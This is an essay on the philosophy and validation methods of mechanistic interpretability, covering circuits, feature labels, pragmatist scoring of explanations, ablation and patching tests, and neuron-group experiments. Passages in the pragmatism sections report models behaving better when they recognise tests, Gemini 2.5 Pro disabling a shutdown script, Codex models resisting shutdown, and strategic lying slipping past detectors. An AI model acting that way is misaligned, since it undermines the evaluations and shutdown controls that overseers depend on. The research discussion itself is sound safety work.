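Interpretability researchers took a similar view early on. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed, from their study of image classifiers, that features are the basic units of neural networks and that circuits consist of features connected by weights. One of their examples was a car detector that draws on detectors for wheels and windows. The network contains only a positive weight between two units. Interpreting that weight as "wheels are evidence of a car" requires labelling both units correctly. If the supposed wheel detector responded to any dark circle, the same weight would need a different explanation.

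This way of thinking has lasted. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams and colleagues describe the idea that features are the fundamental components of networks as a core, though not universal, working assumption of the field.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn the mechanists' demand into a definition. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is about the model itself (not the software around it), falsifiable, *ontic* and *causal-mechanistic*. An ontic explanation refers to real entities, not to idealisations that merely help someone make predictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces the chain from cause to effect without unexplained gaps. A diagram with a box labelled "does something with names" would probably fail the last condition.

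They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from *explanatory faithfulness*. An explanation is faithful in this second sense to the extent that its values for the intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. Explanatory faithfulness is a stricter standard than the one Wang and colleagues used when they compared their circuit's logit difference with the whole network's.

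Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that features are usually not neurons or weights, and that researchers have to posit them, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. Their requirement that component descriptions refer to real entities therefore sets a goal, but researchers still need a way to tell whether a proposed feature, such as one from a sparse autoencoder, meets it.

Even if a node is real, we can still ask what makes it represent one thing and not another. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's *vehicle*, the activity inside the network that carries the information, from its *content*, what the vehicle represents. They say that vehicles have causal relations with one another and that content makes sense of those relations. If so, a researcher could trace the connections between vehicles correctly but be wrong about their content. This gives some support to the view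 that an account of structure can be right independently of the account of the parts, although the paper as a whole treats features as representations that need an account of their content.

Williams and colleagues recommend work by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding on how to test claims about content. Ayonrinde and Jaburi summarise her three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

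- information: the activations correlate with the property closely enough that a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) can detect it;
- use: removing this information makes the network worse at the relevant task;
- misrepresentation: patching the information into a run on another input makes the network more likely to treat that input as having the property when it doesn't.

According to other theories, content depends on a structural match between a network's internal activity and the things it represents. If these theories are right, one can't fully separate content from structure, because what each part represents depends partly on how it relates to the others.

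### One diagram, two predictions

An invented example shows why it matters whether a label is correct. Suppose a network classifies sentences about films as favourable or unfavourable. Node S records whether the evaluative word is positive or negative, and node N responds to negation. Both nodes feed into the output, which normally matches S but is the opposite of S when N is active.

One researcher thinks N represents "the sentence contains a negation", and another thinks it represents "the sentence contains an odd number of negations". The table shows what each label predicts.

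| Sentence | S | N and output, if N detects any negation | N and output, if N detects an odd number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | positive | off, favourable | off, favourable |
| The film was not good | positive | on, unfavourable | on, unfavourable |
| The film was not bad | negative | on, favourable | on, favourable |
| It is not true that the film was not good | positive | on, unfavourable | off, favourable |

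If the researchers test only sentences with at most one negation, both labels will pass. Copying N's activation from "The film was not good" into a run on "The film was good" should make the output unfavourable under either label, so interchange-intervention accuracy can't distinguish them. Harding's criteria can't either, because the two properties coincide on every tested sentence. Nor can explanatory faithfulness, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it over a particular set of inputs, and both labels give N the same values on this set.

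The wiring diagram is correct in either case, since negations affect the output through N and the evaluative word affects it through S. But to predict what the network will do with the last sentence, the researchers also have to decide what N does. The two labels imply different algorithms, because under one the network reverses the verdict if there is any negation, and under the other only if the number of negations is odd. If the researchers choose the wrong label, their claims about membership and wiring can still be true, but their claim about the algorithm will be false for sentences with two negations.

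Someone who thinks structure can stand alone could reply that the algorithm is correct for the sentences tested. That is true, and it is enough if nobody claims more. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability researchers want to explain how networks *generalise*, and a description that holds only for the tested inputs doesn't explain this. The reply is stronger as a point about method, because testing a sentence with two negations would settle the dispute without any theory of representation, provided someone has thought of the rival label.

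Research on whether language models have beliefs ran into a similar problem. According to Williams and colleagues, two studies in 2023 decoded from a model's activations whether statements were true, and one described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". Successful decoding alone could not show that the model had beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes had trouble generalising, and argued that information counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour appropriate to its content. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets to address the problem and used interventions to test whether the relevant components affected the output.

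### Where the decomposition stops

If an account of a system's organisation is only as good as its account of the parts, the same should apply to the account of each part. Someone who says that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small copies a name would also have to explain how the head does the copying. That explanation will mention smaller parts, which need explaining in turn. Unless mechanists have some reason to stop, they can never accept an explanation until someone has explained everything beneath it.

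Neural networks do have a bottom level, their weights and arithmetic, but an account that stops there doesn't help. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers already know essentially everything about this level in formal terms and still don't understand the networks. A description containing every weight would be complete but as uninformative as a circuit that serves as its own interpretation.

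The mechanists' own standards provide part of an answer. As Weiskopf describes Craver's view, even an ideally complete model needs to include only what is relevant in the context, and a coarse model can be correct. So a mechanist can require that the parts exist and are described truly without requiring an analysis of what is inside each one. The details inside head 9.9 would matter only if they changed the explanation, for instance by showing that the head sometimes suppresses the name it attends to.

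This still leaves open what counts as a part. Craver's tests for a real part are that it has a stable set of properties, that several independent methods can detect it, that researchers can manipulate it, and that it exists under normal conditions. These tests could mark suitable places to stop, but more things pass them than mechanists might want. Weiskopf applies them to the "attentional gates" in models of categorisation, which make features such as colour or shape count for more or less. The gates pass all four tests even though a gate need not have a particular location in the brain. Counting such processes as parts might suit interpretability researchers, whose features are often spread across many neurons. But Weiskopf warns that if any distributed process can be a part, it is no longer clear what would not count as a mechanism.

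Williams and colleagues think that how far to break a network down depends on the purpose of the research. They describe mechanisms as nested, so that a neuron's firing is a single activity at one level and the combined activity of many ion channels at the level below. They don't think lower levels are more real, and they reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Controlling a model's outputs might require a different decomposition from detecting deception. On this view, it isn't necessarily a problem that sparse autoencoders divide a model's activations into more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's choices.

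Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think the stopping point depends on the researcher's goals, but they describe it in terms of precision. They adopt Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. Someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to monitor or steer it. A maximally precise explanation would also capture a lot of noise.

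A rule based only on precision can allow false descriptions. Suppose N detects an odd number of negations, and 2% of the sentences the network processes contain two. The label "any negation" will then give wrong predictions for that 2%. A researcher who can tolerate 5% errors would have no reason to look further. But the label would still make a definite, false claim about sentences with two negations, so it isn't a coarser version of the right one.

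The regress is therefore a serious objection to demanding a complete account of the parts, but not to demanding a true one. Researchers can reasonably choose, based on their goals, whether to describe N as a single node or break it down into neurons. But if they describe it as a node, whether it turns off when a sentence contains two negations doesn't depend on their goals.

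## The view that usefulness decides between descriptions

Whether N turns off when a sentence contains two negations is a fact about the network, but it matters only to someone who wants to know about such sentences. Pragmatists base their view of explanation on this observation. They judge a description by how well it helps people answer their questions, such as what the network will output or what would happen if someone altered a component. If two descriptions lead to equally good answers, pragmatists see no need to choose between them. They apply this standard to both structural claims and component descriptions, so they don't require researchers to settle either kind first.

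Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) state this view in detail for neural networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues follow philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen and Nancy Cartwright in treating explanations as models that people use for prediction and control. They hold that there is "no single 'correct' explanation of a neural network". Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, think that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand.

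### Explanations as substitutes

For Méloux and colleagues, an explanation is a *surrogate model*, a simpler substitute that someone consults instead of the network. Before looking for one, the researcher has to choose:

- μ, a distribution over causal questions, which sets how much each question counts. "What does the network output on this sentence?" is such a question, and so is "What would it output if we set this head to zero?";
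- E, the set of admissible explanations, such as all the subgraphs of the network;
- D, a measure of the discrepancy between the network's answer to a question and the surrogate's.

The score of an explanation e is its average discrepancy:

L(e) = average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The best explanation is the one in E with the lowest L. For example, take the two labels for N from the previous section, "any negation" and "an odd number of negations". Suppose the second is true, 2% of sentences contain two negations, and none contain more. The questions are what the network outputs on each sentence, and D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The true label has L = 0 and the false one has L = 0.02. If the researcher leaves sentences with two negations out of μ, both labels have L = 0.

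Some familiar measures are special cases. Interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 − L when μ gives equal weight to every interchange intervention, E contains the possible alignments, and D counts disagreements. Circuit faithfulness is another special case, where the explanations are subgraphs and the question is what happens when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Researchers who use these measures have therefore chosen a μ, an E and a D, usually without listing them.

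Once researchers have chosen μ, E and D, the network determines which explanations score best, so this kind of pragmatism doesn't let them believe whatever they find convenient. Méloux and colleagues admit that someone could choose the three to favour a particular explanation. They ask researchers to report the choices, so that if E contained only a short list of candidates, readers can treat that restriction as an assumption and not a finding.

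### Four ways to go wrong

The framework distinguishes four kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

*Estimation error* comes from limited data. Researchers can try only some of the questions on some of the inputs, so the explanation that does best in their sample may not be the best overall. Méloux and colleagues complain that papers typically report interchange-intervention accuracy as a single number, even though it depends on which pairs of inputs the researchers sampled and often on a partly random search for an alignment. Collecting more data and reporting the uncertainty both help.

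*Misspecification* means that no explanation in E achieves a low L, and the remedy is to widen E. The lowest L that any explanation in E achieves is the residual risk. If a network encoded something in a way that no direction captures, a researcher who considered only directions would find a high residual risk.

*Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations tie for the lowest L, so the evidence isn't enough to choose between them. More data of the same kind doesn't help. The remedy is to ask a new question, which is how Wang and colleagues broke the tie between the name and position labels for head 8.6.

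The fourth failure is making a claim that the measurement doesn't support. A patching experiment can accurately measure a head's effect on the output without showing that the head is *the* place where the mechanism is located. The researcher has to weaken the claim or run a different experiment.

Méloux and colleagues blame non-identifiability for most of the field's unreliable results. They argue that if several explanations fit equally well, incidental choices of dataset or settings will determine which one a method returns, and the explanations may give different predictions for new inputs.

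### Two paths to one output

Their smallest example of non-identifiability is a network with one input, X, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Two internal components copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either copy is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A OR B

The network always outputs X, and either copy, A or B, would be enough to produce it. The candidate circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. To run a circuit, the researcher sets every component outside it to 0.

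Suppose we check only the network's output for each X, as in an ordinary test of faithfulness. In the circuit {A}, B is 0, so the output is A OR 0, which equals X. The circuit {B} gives X for the same reason, and {A, B} gives X because it leaves the network unchanged. All three are perfectly faithful, with L = 0. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1, so its L is p.

Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that passes. This preference rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any other rule that treats the two components alike also scores {A} and {B} equally.

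The questions could also include what happens when someone sets A or B to a fixed value. Setting a component outside a circuit doesn't change that circuit's prediction, because the component stays ablated.

| Question | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | X | X | X | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X | 0 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
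| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X | 0 |

The circuit {A} now makes two kinds of mistake. When B is set to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever X is, but {A} predicts X, which is wrong if X is 0. When A is set to 0, the network still outputs X by way of B, but {A} predicts 0, which is wrong if X is 1. If the five questions are equally likely, its score is

L({A}) = (1 − p)/5 + p/5 = 1/5

By symmetry, {B} also scores 1/5, while {A, B} has the best score, 0. The preference for small circuits had excluded the only circuit that describes both paths.

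The method of ablation matters too. If the researcher had set components outside the circuit to 1 instead of 0, the circuits {A} and {B} would each have returned 1 on every input, and {A, B} would have been the only faithful circuit from the start.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that as long as some admissible explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can reduce the number of perfect explanations but never increase it. Before the interventions, a researcher should have reported that either path suffices, without picking {A} or {B}. In a large network, interventions that distinguish between tied explanations may be hard to find, since a backup path may operate only in some contexts.

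A realist can accept all of this. The interventions distinguished the two descriptions because B really is connected to the output, and "only A matters" was false even when {A} passed every test. Méloux and colleagues say that their argument doesn't require rejecting the idea that a network implements one particular algorithm, but that a realist who wants to find that algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

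But adding questions doesn't always lead to a better explanation. In this example, {A, B} contains every internal component, so the best explanation is the whole network. The same would happen in a language model if E included the entire network, just as every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself. Méloux and colleagues therefore suggest limiting E to explanations that people can follow, and cite evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components. With that limit, the best explanation may be wrong about some questions, and μ determines which mistakes count most.

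### Research programmes based on usefulness

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team said it had been "disappointed by the amount of progress" from such work, including its own. It now measures progress on *proxy tasks*, which are tests, run on current models, that stand in for a longer-term goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests.

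The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They understood little else about the model's internal workings. The Google DeepMind team concludes: "We do not need to achieve deep understanding to do impactful work."

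This is a good argument against requiring a full account of the network, since the auditors could ignore most of its parts. But they still needed to be roughly right about what the subtracted direction represented. According to a footnote in the post, the direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, and subtracting it could then have *caused* the bad behaviour. The team doesn't think this happened, but if it had, the 8% would be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

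The team also regrets measuring progress on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2024 by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity, because it found it unclear what a lower error meant. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers using a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs did help researchers discover unexpected things inside models, including representations of whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. The team thinks even ambitious reverse-engineering should be judged by its results on tasks.

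A proxy task can also test understanding. For example, if a single direction mediates refusal, removing that direction should make a model comply with harmful requests. This is a prediction about what a component does, so a pragmatist can use it to compare descriptions of components.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a similar standard for the whole field. They would judge interpretability by whether its insights "enable concrete decisions and interventions" outside interpretability research. They propose this because they think much of the work has had little practical impact, and that better evaluation criteria would do more to fix this than new methods. They don't want to discourage exploratory research. Barez and colleagues list pragmatic interpretability as one of six orientations in the field and consider none of them best for every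 purpose.

These programmes are mostly about how researchers should spend their time. Someone could accept them and still believe that each network has a single correct description that is too hard to find. Méloux and colleagues go further, since they think the right description depends on the purpose. They also warn that a test of usefulness can mislead in the same way as the salmon study unless researchers compare the result with a suitable baseline and report their uncertainty.

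### When the questions leave out what matters

The main realist objection is that a description may do well on the chosen questions and fail on the inputs that matter most. L is an average, so it can be low despite such failures. A lie detector that is right in 999 cases out of 1,000 has L = 0.001, even if the remaining case is the only one in which the model is lying strategically. Google DeepMind similarly warns that a detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss real deception.

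Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, makes this a reason to aim for full understanding. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, compares fixes that work for unknown reasons to repairing software by changing settings until the fault disappears. Someone who does this has no idea when the fix will stop working. Gao thinks people who understand why a method works are more likely to notice in advance that it is about to fail. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* makes a milder criticism. It accepts proxy tasks but says researchers should state when success on them should carry over to other cases. For instance, if changing a model's activations makes it refuse the tested prompts, that doesn't establish that the change will work against new ways of getting round its refusals.

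Google DeepMind's own work shows the difficulty. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished its maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and when the researchers told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. This explanation was useful and easy to reach, and it required no claims about the model's internal structure. But the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even after being told that it came first. The explanation may well be right about Gemini, but its success there did not show that it would apply to other models.

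The pragmatist reply is to add the missing questions. If strategic lies matter most, μ should give them a large weight, however rare they are. Google DeepMind likewise advises researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy task could diverge from the real goal, and to change the task when it does. *Causality is Key* uses the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same. Only bringing a magnet near them reveals the difference. Similarly, a new kind of experiment may distinguish between two descriptions that have passed every earlier test.

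This reply works if someone has thought of the missing question and can test it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that researchers can rarely test what they ultimately care about, because future models will differ from today's. But realists have a similar problem. One commenter on Gao's post points out that being certain of an answer about a network would require showing that no hidden structure in it could make the answer wrong, which the commenter thinks is impossible.

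Still, component descriptions can help researchers decide which questions to add. Someone who asks whether N counts negations or only detects whether there are any has a reason to try a sentence with two, a reason that perfect scores on simpler sentences would not give them.

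## What validation tests show about wiring, role and content

We could settle what N does by testing the network on a sentence with two negations, but few questions about a network are so easy to test. Researchers usually have to intervene on the network or compare it with something else. Each method tests only some of the five claims in a circuit diagram: membership, wiring, role, content and algorithm.

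*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats validation as the last of three steps, after dividing a network into parts and describing what they do. If a description fails validation, researchers can revise either the description or the division, but the failure alone doesn't show which needs changing. A pass can also mislead, because the test may have checked only one of the claims the researchers hoped to confirm.

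### The Lion King demonstration

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that most neurons in language models have one main job. One demonstration uses a riddle about *The Lion King*, in which Scar kills the father of Simba, the hero. The model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar". Goodfire found a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons using an attribution graph, a map of the internal parts that contributed to an answer on one prompt. When Goodfire removed the group, the model answered "Simba" instead. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) reports that the probability of "Scar" was 0.24 with the group removed, compared with 0.91 with 18 random neurons from the same layers removed.

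The comparison with random neurons makes this a proper experiment, and it shows that something in the group matters for the answer. It doesn't directly test claims about content or algorithm, though many readers will also conclude that these 18 neurons represent *The Lion King*, and perhaps that the network first works out who the hero is and then who killed his father. Yavuz adds that Goodfire's write-up doesn't report how Goodfire chose the number 18, what it replaced the neurons' activations with, or whether fewer neurons would have been enough.

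Yavuz's single-author preprint tries to answer such questions using much smaller models and different neurons, so its results can't refute Goodfire's. In each case Yavuz selected 12 neurons for their effect on an answer and then intervened on every one of their 4,096 subsets. The measure is a margin, the network's raw score for the right answer minus its score for one alternative:

effect = (margin before − margin after) ÷ margin before

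An effect of 0.27 means that the network lost 27% of its margin. Above 1, it prefers the alternative.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

To test a circuit C, researchers usually run the network M on an input x and force every activation a outside the circuit to take some replacement value ã:

F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)), for all a outside C

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reviews the options for ã. Studies have used zeros, averages, values from another input (resampling), and the activations that result from adding random noise to the encoded input. Zeros and noise can put the network in a state it never normally reaches, which may itself cause the damage. Averages and resampled values keep the network closer to normal, but they delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs.

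Yavuz's first experiment shows how much the choice can matter. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz selected 12 neurons by the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 cut the margin between the two options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons left it unchanged. The effect of zeroing any subset of the 12 was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Zeroing the group also had similar effects on rephrased questions and cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

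When Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had on a different capital question, the margin stayed the same, even if the other question had a different correct letter. Using average values from other capital questions didn't change it either. This is evidence against the idea that the group stores facts about capitals, which the earlier results could suggest. The neurons' activations barely changed from question to question. Their median size was 2.53, and their median deviation from the average was 0.12. If a neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its activation, zeroing should therefore have about 20 times the effect of swapping.

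So the claim of membership is true in the sense that the margin depends on these neurons staying near their usual values. Nothing supports a label such as "knows that Paris is the capital of France", and the swaps are evidence against it. The neurons might still carry something that all the questions share, such as the two-option format. Swapping values between questions with the same format can't detect this, but swapping in values from prompts with another format could.

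Circuits defined by ablation also depend on what researchers hold constant. Miller and colleagues identify six choices that go into a faithfulness score, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate nodes or edges. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same choices. When they re-tested published circuits, small, reasonable changes in method often changed the scores significantly. Wang and colleagues, for example, had described their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in terms of edges but tested its faithfulness by ablating whole nodes.

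Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines what task a circuit has to perform. If researchers replace the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their averages over indirect object identification (IOI) sentences, those outputs still indicate that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to supply the right name. Under zero ablation, the circuit might have to supply the grammatical information too. A head that provides this information could therefore belong to the zero-ablation circuit but not the mean-ablation circuit, even in the same network. A claim that a head "belongs to the circuit" is incomplete unless it specifies the ablation used.

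### Patching in both directions, and along one connection

Researchers can destroy a signal by running the network on a normal input and patching in activations from a corrupted one, such as a sentence with different names. They can restore the signal by running the corrupted input and patching in the normal activations. The two procedures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Suppose components A and B both copy an input that is normally 1 and becomes 0 when corrupted. One network outputs A OR B, as in the earlier example with two paths, and another outputs A AND B.

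| Experiment | Output of A OR B | Output of A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run, A corrupted | 1, no damage | 0, signal destroyed |
| Corrupted run, A restored | 1, signal restored | 0, nothing restored |

A researcher who only corrupts components will miss A in the OR network, and one who only restores them will miss it in the AND network. Doing both shows that A matters in each. It also gives evidence about the wiring, since a component that can restore the signal but isn't needed for it must have a backup. Neither procedure alone shows what A represents.

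The direction of patching also matters when testing whole circuits. Miller and colleagues point out that if researchers restore the circuit's normal activations during a corrupted run, the normal signal can also travel through connections that the diagram leaves out. Corrupting every connection outside the circuit during a normal run is a better test of whether the diagram's wiring is complete, because the signal can then reach the output only through the circuit.

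Patching a whole node can't establish a particular connection between nodes. That requires path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to test the connection from head 8.6 to head 9.9. Researchers can also isolate a single route from the input to the output, but the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues consider it often impractical to check them all.

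Path patching is the most direct evidence for wiring. It doesn't determine what travels along the connection, which is why Wang and colleagues needed altered sentences to separate the name signal from the position signal. Patching can test content when the two inputs differ in exactly one respect. If they differ in several, any of them could explain the result. (Patching only one direction within an activation has a further danger, which is that it can switch on a route the network doesn't normally use.)

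### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

A claim that some subgraph is *the* circuit for a behaviour usually implies that the subgraph is enough to produce the behaviour, that the network needs it, and that it has no superfluous parts. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these requirements into three statistical tests:

- equivalence: on a random example, the circuit should outscore the full network about half the time, or |P(circuit scores higher) − ½| < ε for some small ε;
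- independence: once the researchers remove the circuit, how well the rest of the network does on an example should be unrelated to how well the full network does on it;
- minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge the researchers have added at random.

The minimality test needs the added edges because nobody knows in advance how much removing a useless edge changes the score. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, assume it does nothing useful, and measure how much the score changes when they remove one of its edges.

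Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from networks whose creators had written the algorithm into the weights by hand, and these passed all three tests. The other four came from trained transformers. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests but not equivalence. A circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. The IOI circuit failed all three, and so did a circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Shi and colleagues still found the four circuits from trained transformers far from random, but they could remove 20% of the edges in two of them with little effect.

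The equivalence test counts only how often the circuit scores higher than the network, so a circuit that always does very slightly worse will fail, while one with large errors in both directions can pass. All three tests treat the circuit as ideal unless there is enough evidence against it. A poor circuit might therefore pass when there are few examples, which makes a pass less informative than a failure.

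The IOI circuit's failure on the independence test isn't surprising, since Wang and colleagues had already found that other heads compensate for missing name movers. The failures show that the circuit's boundary is imprecise, but they do little to undermine the finding that name movers copy names, which Wang and colleagues tested separately. An account of the parts can therefore hold up when the account of the structure has problems, which is the reverse of the case this report began with.

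Researchers can also test their methods on models with known circuits, such as the two hand-written ones. The right answer for all five claims is known in these models, so researchers can tell a bad method from a badly understood network, which is otherwise hard. But a method that works on such a network may fail on a trained one, whose parts can overlap and compensate for each other.

In 2025 Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on four tasks and five models, most of them ordinary trained language models. Half of the benchmark scores how well methods find the important components and connections, which bears on membership and wiring. The other half scores how well methods locate a given variable from a proposed algorithm in the network's activations, which is closer to content. The most successful approach to finding variables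 learned a rotation of the activations, using the variable's values as a guide. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did no better than raw neurons.

The benchmark is useful for choosing a method but less so for deciding whether a particular explanation is right. This is because its circuit scores measure faithfulness, which depends on the ablation, and its scores for variables presuppose the algorithm that supplied those variables.

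### How many neurons an answer needs

Yavuz's second experiment combines several of these tests on questions that resemble the Lion King riddle. Each question requires two facts. For "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the facts are that the main character is Simba, which Yavuz calls the *bridge*, and that Scar killed Simba's father. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and, for each of three models, kept the 10 or 11 that the model answered correctly by a large enough margin.

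For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a simpler question whose answer is the bridge, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The alternative answer in the margin is now the bridge, so an effect above 1 means that the model ranks "Simba" above "Scar".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that flipped to the bridge after patching all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
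| Answers that flipped after patching 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flipped the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped answers for which two subsets with no neuron in common each sufficed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median effect of patching all 12 from the simpler question | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Median effect of patching all 12 from an unrelated two-fact question | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

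The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, 4 neurons were enough in the Qwen model, 8 in the Llama model and 7 in the Gemma model. If the same is true of Goodfire's demonstration, "these 18 neurons" describes one intervention that works but gives little evidence of how many neurons the network needs.

Simple arithmetic may explain why two non-overlapping subsets can each flip the answer, even if they aren't separate mechanisms. Suppose every neuron's effect is positive and the effects add up. Two such subsets can then exist only if their combined effect is more than twice the margin, which is easy when the margin is small. Yavuz's data fit this account. Among the answers that flipped, such pairs existed for 13 of the 15 with margins below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 with larger margins. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls the analysis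 exploratory. In practice, the neurons' combined effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of their separate effects, which makes it easier for each half of a group to flip the answer on its own.

The experiment also gives better evidence about content than the one on capitals. Patching raised the bridge's score by a median of 4.1 and lowered the right answer's score by 3.7, so it pushed the model towards "Simba" as well as away from "Scar". The groups were also fairly specific to their questions. When Yavuz used one question's neurons on another question, with activations from that other question's own simpler version, the median effect was between 0.09 and 0.18.

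But the last row of the table shows that activations from a question unrelated to Simba produced roughly half the effect, so some of the effect of patching is just disruption. Yavuz therefore doesn't claim that the neurons encode only the bridge.

The result is also ambiguous because the patched activations come from the point where the model is about to answer "Simba". The neurons might hold Simba as an intermediate result, or they might promote "Simba" as the next word. Copying their activations would make the model say "Simba" in either case, but only the first would support the claim that it solves the riddle in two steps. To test the algorithm, one could take the question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands and replace the representation of France with one of Spain. If the network uses the country as an intermediate step, it should answer "Madrid".

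Yavuz's results come from small models and a few dozen questions. The interventions affect only the last token of the prompt, and the selection favours neurons that matter individually, so it may miss some that matter only in combination. These limits make the exact counts an unreliable guide to larger models. They don't affect the main lesson of the capitals experiment, because one group of neurons is enough to show that a group can outperform random neurons, have additive effects and transfer to new questions without carrying the content a researcher might expect.

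### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a proposed algorithm and its labels together. The researcher states which part of the network computes each variable in the algorithm. If a label is right and complete, replacing a node's activation with one from another input on which the variable has the same value shouldn't affect the network's behaviour. The procedure makes these replacements throughout the network, choosing a separate one for each route through it, and measures how much of the original behaviour remains.

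Scrubbing can detect a wrong label in the film-review network. Suppose node N registers whether the number of negations is odd, but a researcher labels it "any negation". Under that label, N should have the same value for "The film was not good" and "It is not true that the film was not good", so scrubbing may copy N's activation from the longer sentence into a run on the shorter one. That turns N off and changes the verdict to favourable. The label therefore fails the test, as long as the researcher's sentences include some with two negations.

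Now suppose the researcher labels N "the exact number of negations". Scrubbing will swap activations only between sentences with equal numbers of negations. N has the same value in any two such sentences, so the swaps don't change the behaviour and the label passes, even though N also has the same value for one negation as for three. Causal scrubbing can therefore detect that a label omits a distinction the network uses, but not that it adds one the network doesn't use. In the extreme case, the label "depends on the entire sentence" allows no swaps between different sentences, so it always passes.

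This gap is serious for claims about content but less so for claims about the algorithm, since extra distinctions don't change the output. Causal scrubbing is still one of the few tests that can reject a wiring diagram because of a wrong label. Miller and colleagues left it out of their experiments because the number of routes means it requires so much computation.

### Scoring a label by its predictions

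A test that takes less computation measures how well the label of a neuron or feature predicts when it is active. In a *detection* test, a language model takes the label and a shuffled set of texts and predicts which texts activate the feature. *Fuzzing* is similar, but it marks particular tokens, and the model predicts whether the feature is active on them. Another method turns the label and the texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then checks whether the label is closer to the texts that activate the feature than to the others.

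Such scores test the part of a content claim that says what activates a feature, but not whether the network uses the feature. In 2023 Jing Huang and colleagues tested both for labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron was active on all and only the texts its label described, and whether changing its activation affected the network's behaviour in line with the label. Even the labels with the highest confidence under GPT-4's own scoring had high error rates, and changing the neurons' activations had little or no such effect.

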